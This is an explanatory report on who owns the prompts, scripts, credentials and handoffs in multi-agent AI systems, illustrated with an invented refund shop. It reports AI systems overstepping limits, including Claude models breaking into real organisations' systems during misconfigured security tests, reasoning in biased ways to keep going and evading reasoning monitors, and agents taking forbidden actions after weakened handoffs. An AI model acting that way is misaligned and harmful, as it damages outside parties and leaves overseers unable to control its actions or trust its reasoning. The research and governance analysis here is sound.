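The people who write skills, third-party agents and the workflow instructions that public projects borrow from one another don't necessarily answer to the people who use them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, centres its analysis on the limits of an organisation's control. An organisation that governs all of its agents can change any of them. When several organisations share a system under agreed rules, each loses some of that power, and on the open internet there may be no central authority.

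In their terms, the refund shop governs every agent in its system, so it could fix all its unowned connections by itself. If it replaced the payment agent with a bank's, it could still appoint someone to own its side of the link. That person could limit the amounts the shop requests and check the replies, but would need the bank's agreement to change how the bank's agent treats a message.

### Credentials that outlive the project

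An agent needs credentials, such as passwords or access tokens, to use other systems. These can keep working after the company has lost interest in the agent. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an Enterprise Management Associates survey of 202 technology and security leaders. About 30% of their organisations' agent pilots had stopped, either indefinitely or for good. Many of these pilots had received credentials and access to live systems, which nobody had removed afterwards.

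Security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of the stalled pilots. Some companies may therefore have stopped using an agent because they thought it was risky, but left its access in place. Cequence Security, which commissioned the survey, sells products in this area. The report gives no count of attacks that used leftover credentials.

The danger depends on the kind of credential. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists as a threat the theft of a bearer credential, which works for anyone who holds it. If the refund shop had abandoned an early payment agent after a trial, a thief could use that agent's token without involving the current agent or its prompt. The payments team might not notice because it would be watching the new agent.

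Ownership would make more difference here than in the McKinsey case. A security team can see that a credential exists, but it may not know whether the project has ended or whether anything still depends on the access, so it may hesitate to revoke it. The project's owner knows both. This is presumably why OWASP, in later guidance described in VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, calls for clear ownership and lifecycle controls for agents' identities.

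A good substitute, already ordinary practice, is to have every credential expire after 90 days unless someone renews it. An abandoned agent then loses its access even when nobody remembers it. The company also learns who still needs the credential, because that person has to ask for the renewal. *Delegation Without Trust* proposes a more thorough version for agents that pass authority to one another, in which each step must be traceable to a human's original permission. With that record, the company could withdraw one person's permission and find every agent that relied on it.

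Expiry is less effective when agents share credentials, because whoever renews an active agent's access also renews it for any abandoned agent on the same account. In the survey, 54.5% of respondents said their organisations required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, while 32.2% said theirs had the rule but didn't enforce it consistently.

### Agents that nobody has listed

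A company can't revoke an agent's access or assign it an owner if it doesn't know the agent exists. In the same survey, 47% of respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. Just over 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the previous 30 days.

Many respondents seemed more confident than their controls justified. Ninety-four percent were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access their work required. Nearly two-thirds had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, and 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation. These last two figures cover mistakes as well as any attacks, and Mascellino doesn't report whether the unlisted agents caused more of these incidents.

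Keeping an inventory of equipment and software is ordinary security practice, and companies can include agents in it. Automated searches of cloud accounts and network traffic can find unregistered agents. Someone still has to decide whether each agent should keep running, just as someone has to decide what to do with the results of Gilat and colleagues' search for the people behind cloud resources.

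An inventory of agents can also miss the connections between them. A ServiceNow customer could have registered every Now Assist agent and still not known which ones could recruit each other, because that depended on the agents' teams and settings. To show these links, the inventory would have to record, for each agent, which other agents can call it, whose privileges it uses and who can write the text it reads. For the refund shop, that last item would show that the payment agent reads a case file containing customers' messages.

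## How can the links between agents hide misaligned behaviour?

Connected agents can do harm even when nobody is attacking them. An AI system is misaligned when its behaviour departs from what the people responsible for it intend. A system of several agents can be misaligned even when each agent passes its own team's tests, because the fault may be in what one agent sends to another or in a goal that nobody set. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on invented tasks, and none of those experiments recorded whether the links between agents had an owner.

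### Testing the model without its harness

Safety tests for language models usually send a question straight to the model and score the reply. In a product, the question often reaches the model through a harness, which may first shorten it, split it or add other text. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much difference this makes by testing each of six leading models directly and through three harnesses. The questions came from four collections, which test for social bias, false beliefs, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One harness had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, another used several agents, and the third, called map-reduce, split each question among separate workers and combined their answers.

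Across 60,112 scored answers, the first two harnesses each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. Gringras had decided in advance to treat scores within two points of each other as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

A faulty handoff probably explains part of the map-reduce result. Many of the questions were multiple choice, but the step that split them up usually dropped the options. Gringras checked 150 inputs to that step and found options in 75 of them, but in no more than five of the inputs at any worker's position. The workers therefore answered in their own words, and the final step, which did have the options, turned their answers into a choice. Switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras attributes that gap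 to how each format measures safety, so the model may have been no less safe than before.

The refund shop could make a similar mistake. Its policy agent may choose reliably between a refund, a replacement and a refusal when its input lists all three. If the orchestrator forwards a complaint without that list, the agent may offer the customer something the shop doesn't allow. The compliance team's tests would still pass because they include the list.

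The averages conceal large differences between models. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy questions fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. If one team chooses the model and another maintains the harness, either could change the system's behaviour without expecting to. But the type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of test. The study is a good reason to test each combination of model and harness, but it doesn't show that harnesses generally make models less safe. Some may make them safer. Gringras cites Rosser and Foerster, whose automated search for safer arrangements of agents improved safety by 79.4%.

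*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that safety behaviour can change when researchers put an unchanged model into a harness for scientific work. The agents didn't become uniformly worse at answering scientific questions, so a team that monitored only answer quality might miss this. The researchers don't yet know which parts of the harness caused the change in safety behaviour. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing only the harness could also substantially alter which models did best on one test of web tasks, although the rankings on another test were much more stable.

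An effect may appear only when several parts work together, as with Claude Code's word limits. A model's developer can't test every harness that customers will build, and each team in the refund shop would test its own agent. Somebody needs to be assigned to test the assembled system, but these studies don't show how often companies fail to do that.

### How a limit turns into a suggestion

Rules can also get lost between agents. Suppose the refund shop states its 200-euro limit only in the instructions that open each case, and each agent has to pass the limit on to the next. If each handoff has a 95% chance of preserving the limit, independently of the others, the chance that it gets through five handoffs is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, so the last agent would not receive it in about 23 of every 100 cases. Yet each team could accurately report that its own handoff preserves the limit 95% of the time. For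 the whole chain to preserve it 95% of the time, each handoff would have to do so about 99% of the time.

Real handoffs probably aren't independent. If agents tend to drop limits with certain wordings, most losses will happen early and the remaining limits will be less likely to be dropped, so more than 77% may survive. If each summary softens the wording a little, later handoffs will be more likely to drop a limit, and fewer than 77% will survive.

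In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems that includes faulty specifications and lost context. In several 2026 experiments, researchers tracked particular requirements from one agent to the next.

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues studied cases where an agent must not act until someone has resolved an obstacle. In one example, a reviewing agent notices that a summary can't go to a vendor because nobody has given the required security approval. The handoff still mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent then asks to send the summary.

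The researchers ran 1,296 trials with six model configurations. In every trial, the reviewing agent had correctly identified the obstacle. A second step wrote the handoff for another agent, which chose what to do without seeing the full policy. When the handoff carried the obstacle over directly, this agent never chose a forbidden action. When the handoff left the approval for someone later in the process to resolve, which the researchers call "ownership deferral", the agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of trials, the highest rate in the main comparison. Summarising over several simulated handoffs weakened or removed the obstacle more often than ownership deferral did (97.2% of trials, compared with 76.7%), but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9%.

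Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and tried to repair them by adding four pieces of information: a label marking the obstacle as a reason to stop, the condition to meet first, the authority who could resolve it, and a safe alternative. In a separate test, they left the handoffs unchanged and told the agent to check for visible authorisation before acting.

| Change | Agent recognised the obstacle | Agent chose a forbidden action |
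|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Added all four pieces | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Added all but the stop label | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Added all but the condition | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Added all but the responsible authority | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Added all but the safe alternative | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Left the handoff alone but told the agent to check authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |

In the last row, the agent nearly always acted acceptably, but the handoff was as damaged as before. Another agent that received the same handoff without the extra instruction could still misbehave, and a company that looked only at final actions would see almost nothing to fix.

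In the ownership deferral result, the "owner" is whoever can approve a particular request, not the person who maintains the handoff, so the result does not prove that missing owners cause harm. Naming that authority also made little difference once the other three pieces were in place, although some handoffs still mentioned the authority elsewhere. The stop label mattered more. The tasks were artificial, and telling the agent that caveats alone were no reason to stop probably raised the rate of forbidden actions.

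*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for limits that still appear in the first prompt or the final explanation but no longer govern what the agents do. It proposes keeping limits in a signed record, passing that record along with each task, and checking it before any critical action.

A signed record is useful only if it was correct to begin with. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an orchestrator turn each request into a list of requirements, each with an exact quotation and a rule that a program could check. The program caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model checking the same decisions caught 59.0%. When the researchers supplied a correct list, the remaining violations disappeared, so those errors had come from the orchestrator's reading of the request.

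Those figures are for one small model and include tests with an attacker. Without an attacker, two other small models broke requirements slightly more often with signed lists than with ordinary structured messages (11.1% against 2.8%, and 16.7% against 8.3%), though the researchers didn't test whether these differences were due to chance. Adding safeguards to a link therefore doesn't necessarily prevent accidental losses. Chen and colleagues also cite a simpler approach, giving each agent the original request again, which reduced unauthorised actions.

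Ordinary code in front of the payment service is an even simpler way to enforce the shop's refund limit. It can reject any refund above 200 euros, whatever messages the agents have exchanged. A rule such as "wait for compliance if the customer disputes the delivery date" is harder to enforce in code, so the agents may have to pass it on in messages. Someone would then need the authority to make all the teams use the same stop label.

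### Whose instructions an agent should follow

Even a complete message can cause trouble if the receiving agent misjudges whether it is an order. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic also uses it to train them. It uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to. The three types of principal are Anthropic, operators (companies and individuals who build on Claude, typically by writing a system prompt) and users. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are.

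When one instance of Claude, the orchestrator, directs others as subagents, it acts as the operator, the user or both for each of them. Anthropic wants Claude to treat an operator's messages roughly like those of a fairly trusted manager, within limits Anthropic sets. The orchestrator should treat what the subagents send back as information, even if it contains instructions, just as it should with documents, search results and tool outputs. Claude also doesn't have to obey agents that aren't its principals, such as one negotiating for someone else, and may treat them with suspicion if they are hostile.

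This is a sensible defence against planted instructions, though it doesn't stop an orchestrator from passing one on as its own request. It also means that one agent's refusal doesn't by itself bind another, which a company could overlook. If the refund shop's agents all ran on Claude, the orchestrator would treat a refusal from the policy agent as information. The refusal would be binding only because a sentence in the orchestration prompt requires the policy agent's approval before a case goes to payment. If one of the prompt's many editors deleted that sentence to save space, refusals from the compliance team's agent would become advice, even though the agent itself hadn't changed.

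Operators accept responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms when they agree to Anthropic's usage policies. This makes the operator as a whole responsible, but the operator still decides which of its teams looks after the orchestration prompt.

The passage on orchestrators concerns Claude directing other instances of Claude. An orchestrator from another developer may have learned different rules, so a company that mixes models can't assume they all rank instructions the same way. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that roles are sometimes ambiguous, ask Claude to use discernment, and expect to give more detailed guidance. The existing rules are brief for a product in which agents exchange most of the messages, but *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is too harsh in saying that the document "doesn't really consider" communication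 between agents.

The constitution states intentions and warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match them, so it can't show how reliably Claude follows these rules among other agents.

### Goals for each agent but not for the system

Even if every handoff in the refund shop is complete and every agent weighs each message correctly, the agents may still pursue goals that, taken together, don't match the shop's.

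Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) consider this problem in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. They assume that one organisation controls all the agents. The table lists the six main failure modes they identify, with invented examples from the refund shop.

| Failure mode | What happens | Possible example |
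|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Other agents accept one agent's error and build on it | The intake agent misreads an order number, and the shop refunds the wrong order |
| Communication failures | Agents misinterpret or lose information, or get stuck in a loop | The policy and payment agents keep asking each other for the amount |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input | All four agents misread the same date |
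| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce an error instead of judging independently | A reviewing agent agrees with the policy agent's wrong amount |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent assumes the wrong things about what another knows or aims to do | The payment agent proceeds as if the policy agent had seen the delivery record |
| Mixed motives | Agents meet their own goals but produce a poor result overall | The intake agent closes cases quickly by forwarding incomplete ones |

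The last of these, mixed motives, is the most relevant to the question of ownership. Reid and colleagues describe companies whose departments automate their own work separately and then connect the results. For example, a personnel agent that processes a new employee has to coordinate with an IT agent that provides access and a finance agent that sets up payroll. Each agent's goal suits its department but may not suit the company as a whole. Reid and colleagues consider mixed motives a greater danger here than when an orchestrator assigns parts of a single task.

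In the refund shop, support might measure how quickly its agent closes cases. Compliance might count the refunds that break the rules, payments might count failed transfers, and messaging might track how customers rate the emails. All four agents could meet their targets while the shipping error in the glue script kept costing customers money. To catch the error, someone would have to set another target, such as the share of customers who receive the correct amount, and check it.

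Reid and colleagues' guidance for risk managers argues from plausible but hypothetical examples. In one, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K" on a chart as "105K", and a purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units. They don't count how often such failures happen or compare companies that set a goal for the whole system with companies that don't. They assume one organisation controls all the agents, so if they are right, common control isn't enough by itself to prevent these failures. They recommend testing the connected system in stages, from simulation to limited real use.

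Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, look to research on human organisations for ways to make agents more reliable. They note that a provider's design decisions determine who is accountable when a system fails, and that people often pay less attention to this at first than to performance. Their position paper has no data on how companies divide that responsibility.

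Someone who sets a goal for the whole system also has to know which agents are connected. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI shared an unsanctioned message board that year.

### A simulation connected to the internet

Failed tests at Anthropic show how a faulty link can make misaligned behaviour look like an honest mistake. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found three such incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, and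 later a fourth.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database | Kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise |
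| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic hadn't yet studied this in depth |

The faulty link was between a prompt and the environment it described, not between two agents, since each run involved only one. Anthropic provided the prompt, and an outside partner, Irregular, provided the environment. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two organisations and says that neither knew about the open connection.

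Anthropic doesn't name anyone responsible for keeping the prompt and the environment in agreement. It says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, and that both organisations could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. The link may well have had no owner, but the published account doesn't rule out that someone had the duty and didn't carry it out. Anthropic has since approached the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

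Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026) describes new rules for partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Partners have to verify the environment before every test and state in the prompt what the model may and may not attack. They should also write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

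That last rule would be useful beyond security tests. A claim about the environment becomes false when someone changes the environment, whereas an instruction still applies. If the payment agent's prompt includes the claim that compliance has approved every refund, that claim will be wrong whenever a case skips approval. An instruction to pay only when the record contains an approval would still work.

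In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to a harness and operations failure than an alignment failure, because the models had received false information. By September it had changed its mind, and it now believes the models reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and pursued their task recklessly.

To test the innocent explanation, researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited what it could see. Making it clearer that the environment was real didn't meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In its September assessment, Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic was also assessing its own products,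 although METR had agreed to investigate independently.

The false statement in the prompt may have contributed to the attacks, and it gave both the models and the people investigating them a ready excuse. It could also have misled an automated monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

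Anthropic believes the break-ins wouldn't have happened in a properly isolated environment, so an owner who checked the environment would probably have prevented them. But Anthropic hadn't found misalignment this severe in its pre-release tests, so the same tendencies might have gone unnoticed for longer if the environment had worked as intended.

### What an owner might not fix

These incidents are also good evidence for the view that the problem lies in models and tests, and that appointing owners wouldn't fix it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain some of the improvement, but it is cautious about the comparison because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that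 the environment was simulated.

There is also evidence that tidier instructions don't always change behaviour. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions with Claude Code in which most versions of the project's instruction file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with a particular comment. He varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the instruction, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted it. None of these made a detectable difference. For length and contradictions, the statistics favoured no effect, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one.

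Compliance did fall during a session, with the odds dropping by about 5.6% for each further function, and it differed by 26.2 percentage points between two of the coding tasks. An owner wouldn't have changed either effect by keeping the files short and consistent. But the requested comment was trivial, so the result may not apply to rules that require judgement, such as when to delay a refund. It also covers one agent reading files, not a message passing through several agents.

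Someone has to be responsible for better testing, but that may not require an owner for every link. One person could run realistic cases through the whole refund system and find a missing limit or a wrong amount without being responsible for any of the prompts. They would still need someone with the authority to fix any problems they found.

Even then, the cause could be hard to find. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of Collective AI* that developers of multi-agent systems still work largely by trial and error and can't reliably tell which design choices improve performance. They don't discuss safety, but an owner trying to trace a bad outcome to one of ten links would face much the same problem.

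The refund shop buys its models, so no owner there could retrain one that takes reckless shortcuts. An owner could still reduce the damage, for instance by having ordinary code block large payments and by making sure the prompts describe the system accurately.

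## How do organisations assign ownership, and what do official rules ask?

Companies can assign ownership of a prompt or script by attaching a name to a business process, a folder of code, a stored prompt or an agent's account. The refund shop's shipping correction is a good way to compare these methods. In that example, the compliance team fixes its agent's prompt, but the glue script still subtracts the fee. A good arrangement would involve someone who knows the script before the correction goes live, and would tell the shop whom to call if refunds still went wrong.

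### GitLab's three homes for a prompt

GitLab's *Prompts are Process*, a page in the software company's public handbook, treats a prompt as a business process written for a machine. A well-run company shares the instructions that its people follow repeatedly, tracks changes to them and makes someone accountable for them. GitLab wants the same for prompts. If every salesperson keeps a private prompt for preparing for calls, a sales director who wants the team to sell differently has no single text to change.

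The policy assigns each prompt to one of three kinds of owner. If the prompt relates directly to using or changing one code repository, the repository's maintainers own it. If it serves one business function, such as marketing, the executive in charge of that function owns it, and an "AI Transformation Owner" who works there maintains the official version. If it benefits the whole company, the most suitable central department owns it. When it is unclear which department that is, a central team that supports AI tools takes the prompt temporarily.

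Anyone at GitLab may write a prompt for personal use. To share it beyond a small pilot group, the builder has to say whose process it describes, where it belongs, whether the owner is ready, where others can review changes, and whether the owner wants the work done this way. Prompts that involve sensitive data, regulated work or commitments to customers get a more extensive review.

Most of the refund shop's material would be easy to assign. The head of compliance would own the policy agent's prompt, and the maintainers of the relevant repository would own the glue script. The orchestration prompt is harder because it serves five teams. It might go to whichever executive is responsible for refunds, or to a central department. Either way it would get an owner, because the central team takes whatever nobody else claims, a default that the shop's current arrangements lack.

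The shipping correction would still go wrong because it concerns one function's prompt, so the head of compliance can approve it without asking the people who maintain the script. The prompt and the script both have owners, but the policy assigns no one to maintain the assumption that connects them. The handbook page also gives no figures on how many of GitLab's prompts have an owner in practice.

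### CODEOWNERS files

GitHub's CODEOWNERS file is more mechanical, because GitHub automatically asks the people or teams named in it for a review. The refund shop's file could look like this:

```
/agents/policy/              @shop/compliance
/agents/payment/             @shop/payments
/glue/policy-to-payment.py   @shop/payments
/orchestrator/prompt.md      @shop/platform
```

When GitHub requests a review from an owner, the change can still be merged without the owner's approval unless the project has turned on a separate setting that requires it.

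*Automated Code Review Assignments* found that 675 of the 10,000 projects with the most stars on GitHub had one of these files, and 645 of those files were valid. The median file had two rules. In 244 of the files, the only rule was an asterisk, which assigns the same owners to everything. Coverage was usually very high or very low, with 430 projects assigning owners to at least 90% of their files and 127 to no more than 10%. High coverage doesn't necessarily mean that the owners know the code. If the refund shop wrote one line that gave everything to the platform team, all its files would have an owner, even if the team had never opened the glue script.

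The researchers then picked one recent change to an owned file in each of 162 projects. A named owner had reviewed, approved or merged it in 42% of the high-coverage projects and 38% of the low-coverage ones. These figures are somewhat too low, because many rules name a team whose members outsiders can't see. But among 120 other projects that named individual owners and had at least ten suitable changes, owners had approved at least 90% of those changes in only 15 projects, so many projects seem to treat the file as a suggestion.

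In 139 projects whose ownership files named individuals, those people did 26% more review work per pull request in the year after the project adopted the file than in the year before, and 36% more approving and merging. The total number of reviewing actions per pull request barely changed, while the named owners' share rose from 20% to 25%, so the file mainly moved reviewing towards them. That could be worthwhile if they know the code better, but the study didn't count defects. It also had no comparison group of projects without the file, and its data end in October 2024, before agent instruction files such as AGENTS.md were in use.

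Seventy-nine percent of the individual owners weren't among their project's 100 most frequent contributors. Projects evidently appoint people to approve work they seldom write, so a compliance officer who never edits code could own the refund rules in a prompt.

For the shipping correction, GitHub would request a review only from the compliance team, because the script hasn't changed. The shop could add the payments team as a second reviewer of the policy prompt, but only if somebody already knew that the script depended on that prompt. The file doesn't cover prompts that managers edit on a settings page.

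### Does approval slow the work down?

The obvious objection to these ownership rules is that they add bureaucracy, since an engineer who can fix a prompt in five minutes may have to wait two days for someone in another department to agree.

GitLab replies that the owned model is "faster, not slower, once it exists". A single edit updates everyone, whereas a company without an owner has to change how it works through a hundred separate edits to private prompts. This is a good answer where many people keep their own copies, but the refund shop's five teams already share one orchestration prompt. An owner would add a step without saving them any copying, so any benefit would have to come from fewer errors. A single source also spreads mistakes as quickly as improvements, as happened with Grok.

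The evidence from public code doesn't suggest that adopting CODEOWNERS causes a large delay. *Automated Code Review Assignments* compared the trend in pull request merge times before and after projects adopted it. The trend shifted downwards in 19.3% of projects and upwards in 13%, with no statistically significant change in about 65%. Many of these projects probably didn't make approval compulsory, so the result is weaker evidence about projects that do.

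Compulsory approval could stall work when a project has few owners, and the median project named a single individual. If that person has to approve every change, work stops when they go on holiday. The researchers suggest naming more people or rotating the job, though they didn't measure such bottlenecks. In the shop, having two approvers from the same team would be an easy precaution.

### Prompt registries

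A prompt registry is a database from which a live product fetches its prompts. The shop's program fetches whichever version of the orchestration prompt has the "production" label. Langfuse's *How to organize, version, and test hundreds of prompts* describes one commercial registry. Every save creates a new version that nobody can alter. Someone releases a version by moving the "production" label to it, and undoes the release by moving the label back. Running programs check for changes every 60 seconds by default, so a new prompt reaches customers in about a minute without a software release.

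An administrator can protect the label so that other members can write and test new versions but can't release them. In the refund shop, this would let many people edit the orchestration prompt but only a few approve it. It might also have stopped the edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025, if whoever made it wasn't an administrator.

A person's role in the project determines whether they can release a prompt. If the payments and compliance teams shared a project, a payments administrator could therefore release a compliance prompt. To give each team its own approvers, the shop would probably need to split its prompts among several projects.

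Other registries record ownership more directly. AWS's *Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations to reflect evolving business needs* recommends that every entry list an owner, purpose, intended agent, expected behaviour and test criteria. It also recommends that the registry block any release that lacks approval or scores too low. Mistral's *Your Prompts and Skills need a system of record* (2026) describes a product in which every prompt has a named owner and is visible only to its creator until they promote it to a workspace. This resembles GitLab's gate, except that software enforces it. All three companies sell these tools, and none reports whether customers had fewer failures after adopting them. A compulsory owner field can also go out of date, as ownership records at Facebook did.

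Registries can also create connections between prompts. In Langfuse, several prompts can include the same stored passage. The shop could use this to keep its refund rules in one place, but if the compliance team released a new version, the orchestration prompt would change without the platform team's approval. The platform team could avoid this by keeping its prompt on a specific version of the passage, but would then have to remember to update it.

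A program can also carry a built-in copy of a prompt, in case it starts while the registry is unavailable. Langfuse thinks most teams don't need one. The copy sits outside the registry and could become outdated, like the instructions that returned to Grok in July 2025.

A registry might make the problem with the shipping correction more likely. The compliance team could release its new prompt within a minute, while the matching change to the script waited for the next software release. AWS presents independent releases as an advantage, which is true when no other component relies on the prompt's output. But the team could reverse the correction just as quickly once customers complained.

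### One central team

A company can avoid divided responsibility by giving one team all the prompts and glue code that connect its agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes an example from the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore, whose application uses three agents, working mostly in sequence, to draft parts of internal reports.

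PwC's "AI Factory" designs and maintains the whole application, including the prompts, choice of model and tool settings. It also monitors the models for changes and manages updates. A separate "use case owner" confirms that the application suits its purpose and is accountable for its responsible use. A technology risk team advises on controls, and staff check the drafts before using them.

If the refund shop copied this, its platform team would write every prompt and script, using rules supplied by compliance. The same people would then see both sides of the shipping calculation and have a fair chance of noticing the mismatch. But they would also have to learn about refunds, payments and customer messages, and the other teams might have to wait for changes. Lucent's regional centres made similar complaints about the team that ran the company's core software. GitLab considered having a central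 team build everything but decided against it because it wanted employees to keep experimenting.

PwC's account gives no error rates. PwC's application also tolerates errors better than the shop's, because a person reads each draft before anyone relies on it, while the shop may pay a refund before anyone checks it.

### Written contracts between components

Liu and colleagues, whose design assigns an owner to each layer of an agent system, also specify the information the layers must exchange. Each skill, their term for a packaged business capability, has a contract that covers its goal, the form of its inputs and outputs, the conditions for using it, its effects on the outside world, its tests and its version. A contract for the shop's policy agent might contain the following.

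| Part of the contract | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Decide whether the rules allow a refund, and how much |
| Input | Order number, complaint, delivery record |
| Output | Verdict, amount in euros, whether the amount includes shipping |
| Condition | The customer has complained about a delivered order |
| Permitted effects | May write to the case file, may not send money |
| Tests | Sample orders with and without a shipping charge |
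| Version | 12 |

The design also specifies what each side does not control. For example, a skill can't grant itself credentials, and the infrastructure that runs it can't reinterpret its task. Before a run, a program checks the whole planned path through the system. The ServiceNow customers in AppOmni's scenario would have needed this kind of check.

Under such a scheme, the shipping correction would change the policy agent's output and therefore its contract. The program could then block version 13 from connecting to a script written for version 12 until someone updated the script. This works only if someone thought to include shipping in the contract and, as with the Mars Climate Orbiter's specification, someone checks that real messages follow it.

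Liu and colleagues have tested parts of the design in two small programs. One gave the expected result for all 256 invented combinations of tasks and machines, and the other for 1,024 invented combinations of faults. These programs tested only the logic, not how the design works in a company. Existing skills are also far from meeting such contracts. Almost 99% of the 138,133 skill files in a collection Liu and colleagues cite from public projects began with a structured header. This shows that a name and a description are customary, but not that the files declare their outputs, effects or versions.

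Automatic checks may add little delay to each request. In another system the paper cites, checking a fixed set of rules took 0.021 milliseconds per request, which the paper treats as a minimum for its own, more elaborate design. For the shop, most of the delay would come from getting compliance and payments to agree on the contract.

### A human sponsor for every agent

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents identities that a company can manage much as it manages staff accounts. Microsoft distinguishes an owner, who handles technical matters such as settings and credentials, from a sponsor, who represents the business. The sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the agent should keep its access and when to retire it. Every agent identity needs at least one sponsor. Microsoft also requires a sponsor for a blueprint, the template for creating such identities, but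 only recommends an owner.

Putting a person's name on each agent would help with abandoned pilot projects whose credentials still work. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* lists automatic transfer of sponsorship, which helps prevent records with no current sponsor, though a new sponsor may know nothing about the agent. Finding a suitable person is harder than recording a name, and Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* rates the effort as medium because the right people may be spread across many teams.

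A company can meet the sponsor requirement without deliberately choosing a sponsor, because the default sponsor of a new agent is whoever created it, according to the consultancy Simform. Entra Diff (2026), a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records that a sponsor can be a group and that one agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors. If the refund shop made all five teams sponsors of the payment agent, it would meet the requirement but still have no particular person to ask about the agent.

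The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described a worse outcome, the "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Microsoft's sponsors look exposed to such blame because they are accountable "without technical administrative access". The payment agent's sponsor, for example, might have to explain months of short refunds caused by a script they had never seen.

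However, sponsors can disable or delete the agent identity, according to Entra Diff's record. That is enough to stop serious harm, but it is excessive for a wrong shipping fee because it would stop every refund. Elish's concept is a good argument against naming people who can't change anything, but a much weaker argument against having owners at all. Owners have the control that a scapegoat lacks if they approve changes, see what customers receive and can make another team repair its part.

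Overloaded approvers can also become scapegoats. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, since very few rejections or very fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping. The shop could monitor its prompt approvals in the same way. A low rejection rate might only mean the proposals were good, so someone would also need to reread a few of them.

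### The shipping correction under each arrangement

The table assumes that the shop adopts one arrangement at a time.

| Arrangement | Who approves the corrected prompt | Whom the shop calls when refunds are wrong | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab's policy | Compliance | Not specified | Whether the script still fits the prompt |
| CODEOWNERS | Compliance, if approval is compulsory | Not specified | Prompts kept outside the repository |
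| Prompt registry | Anyone with the right to release it | The listed owner, if there is one | The script and other ordinary code |
| Central team | Platform team | Platform team | Refund rules that nobody passes on to it |
| Contracts | Policy agent's owner, after automatic checks | Owner of the layer that failed | Anything missing from the contract |
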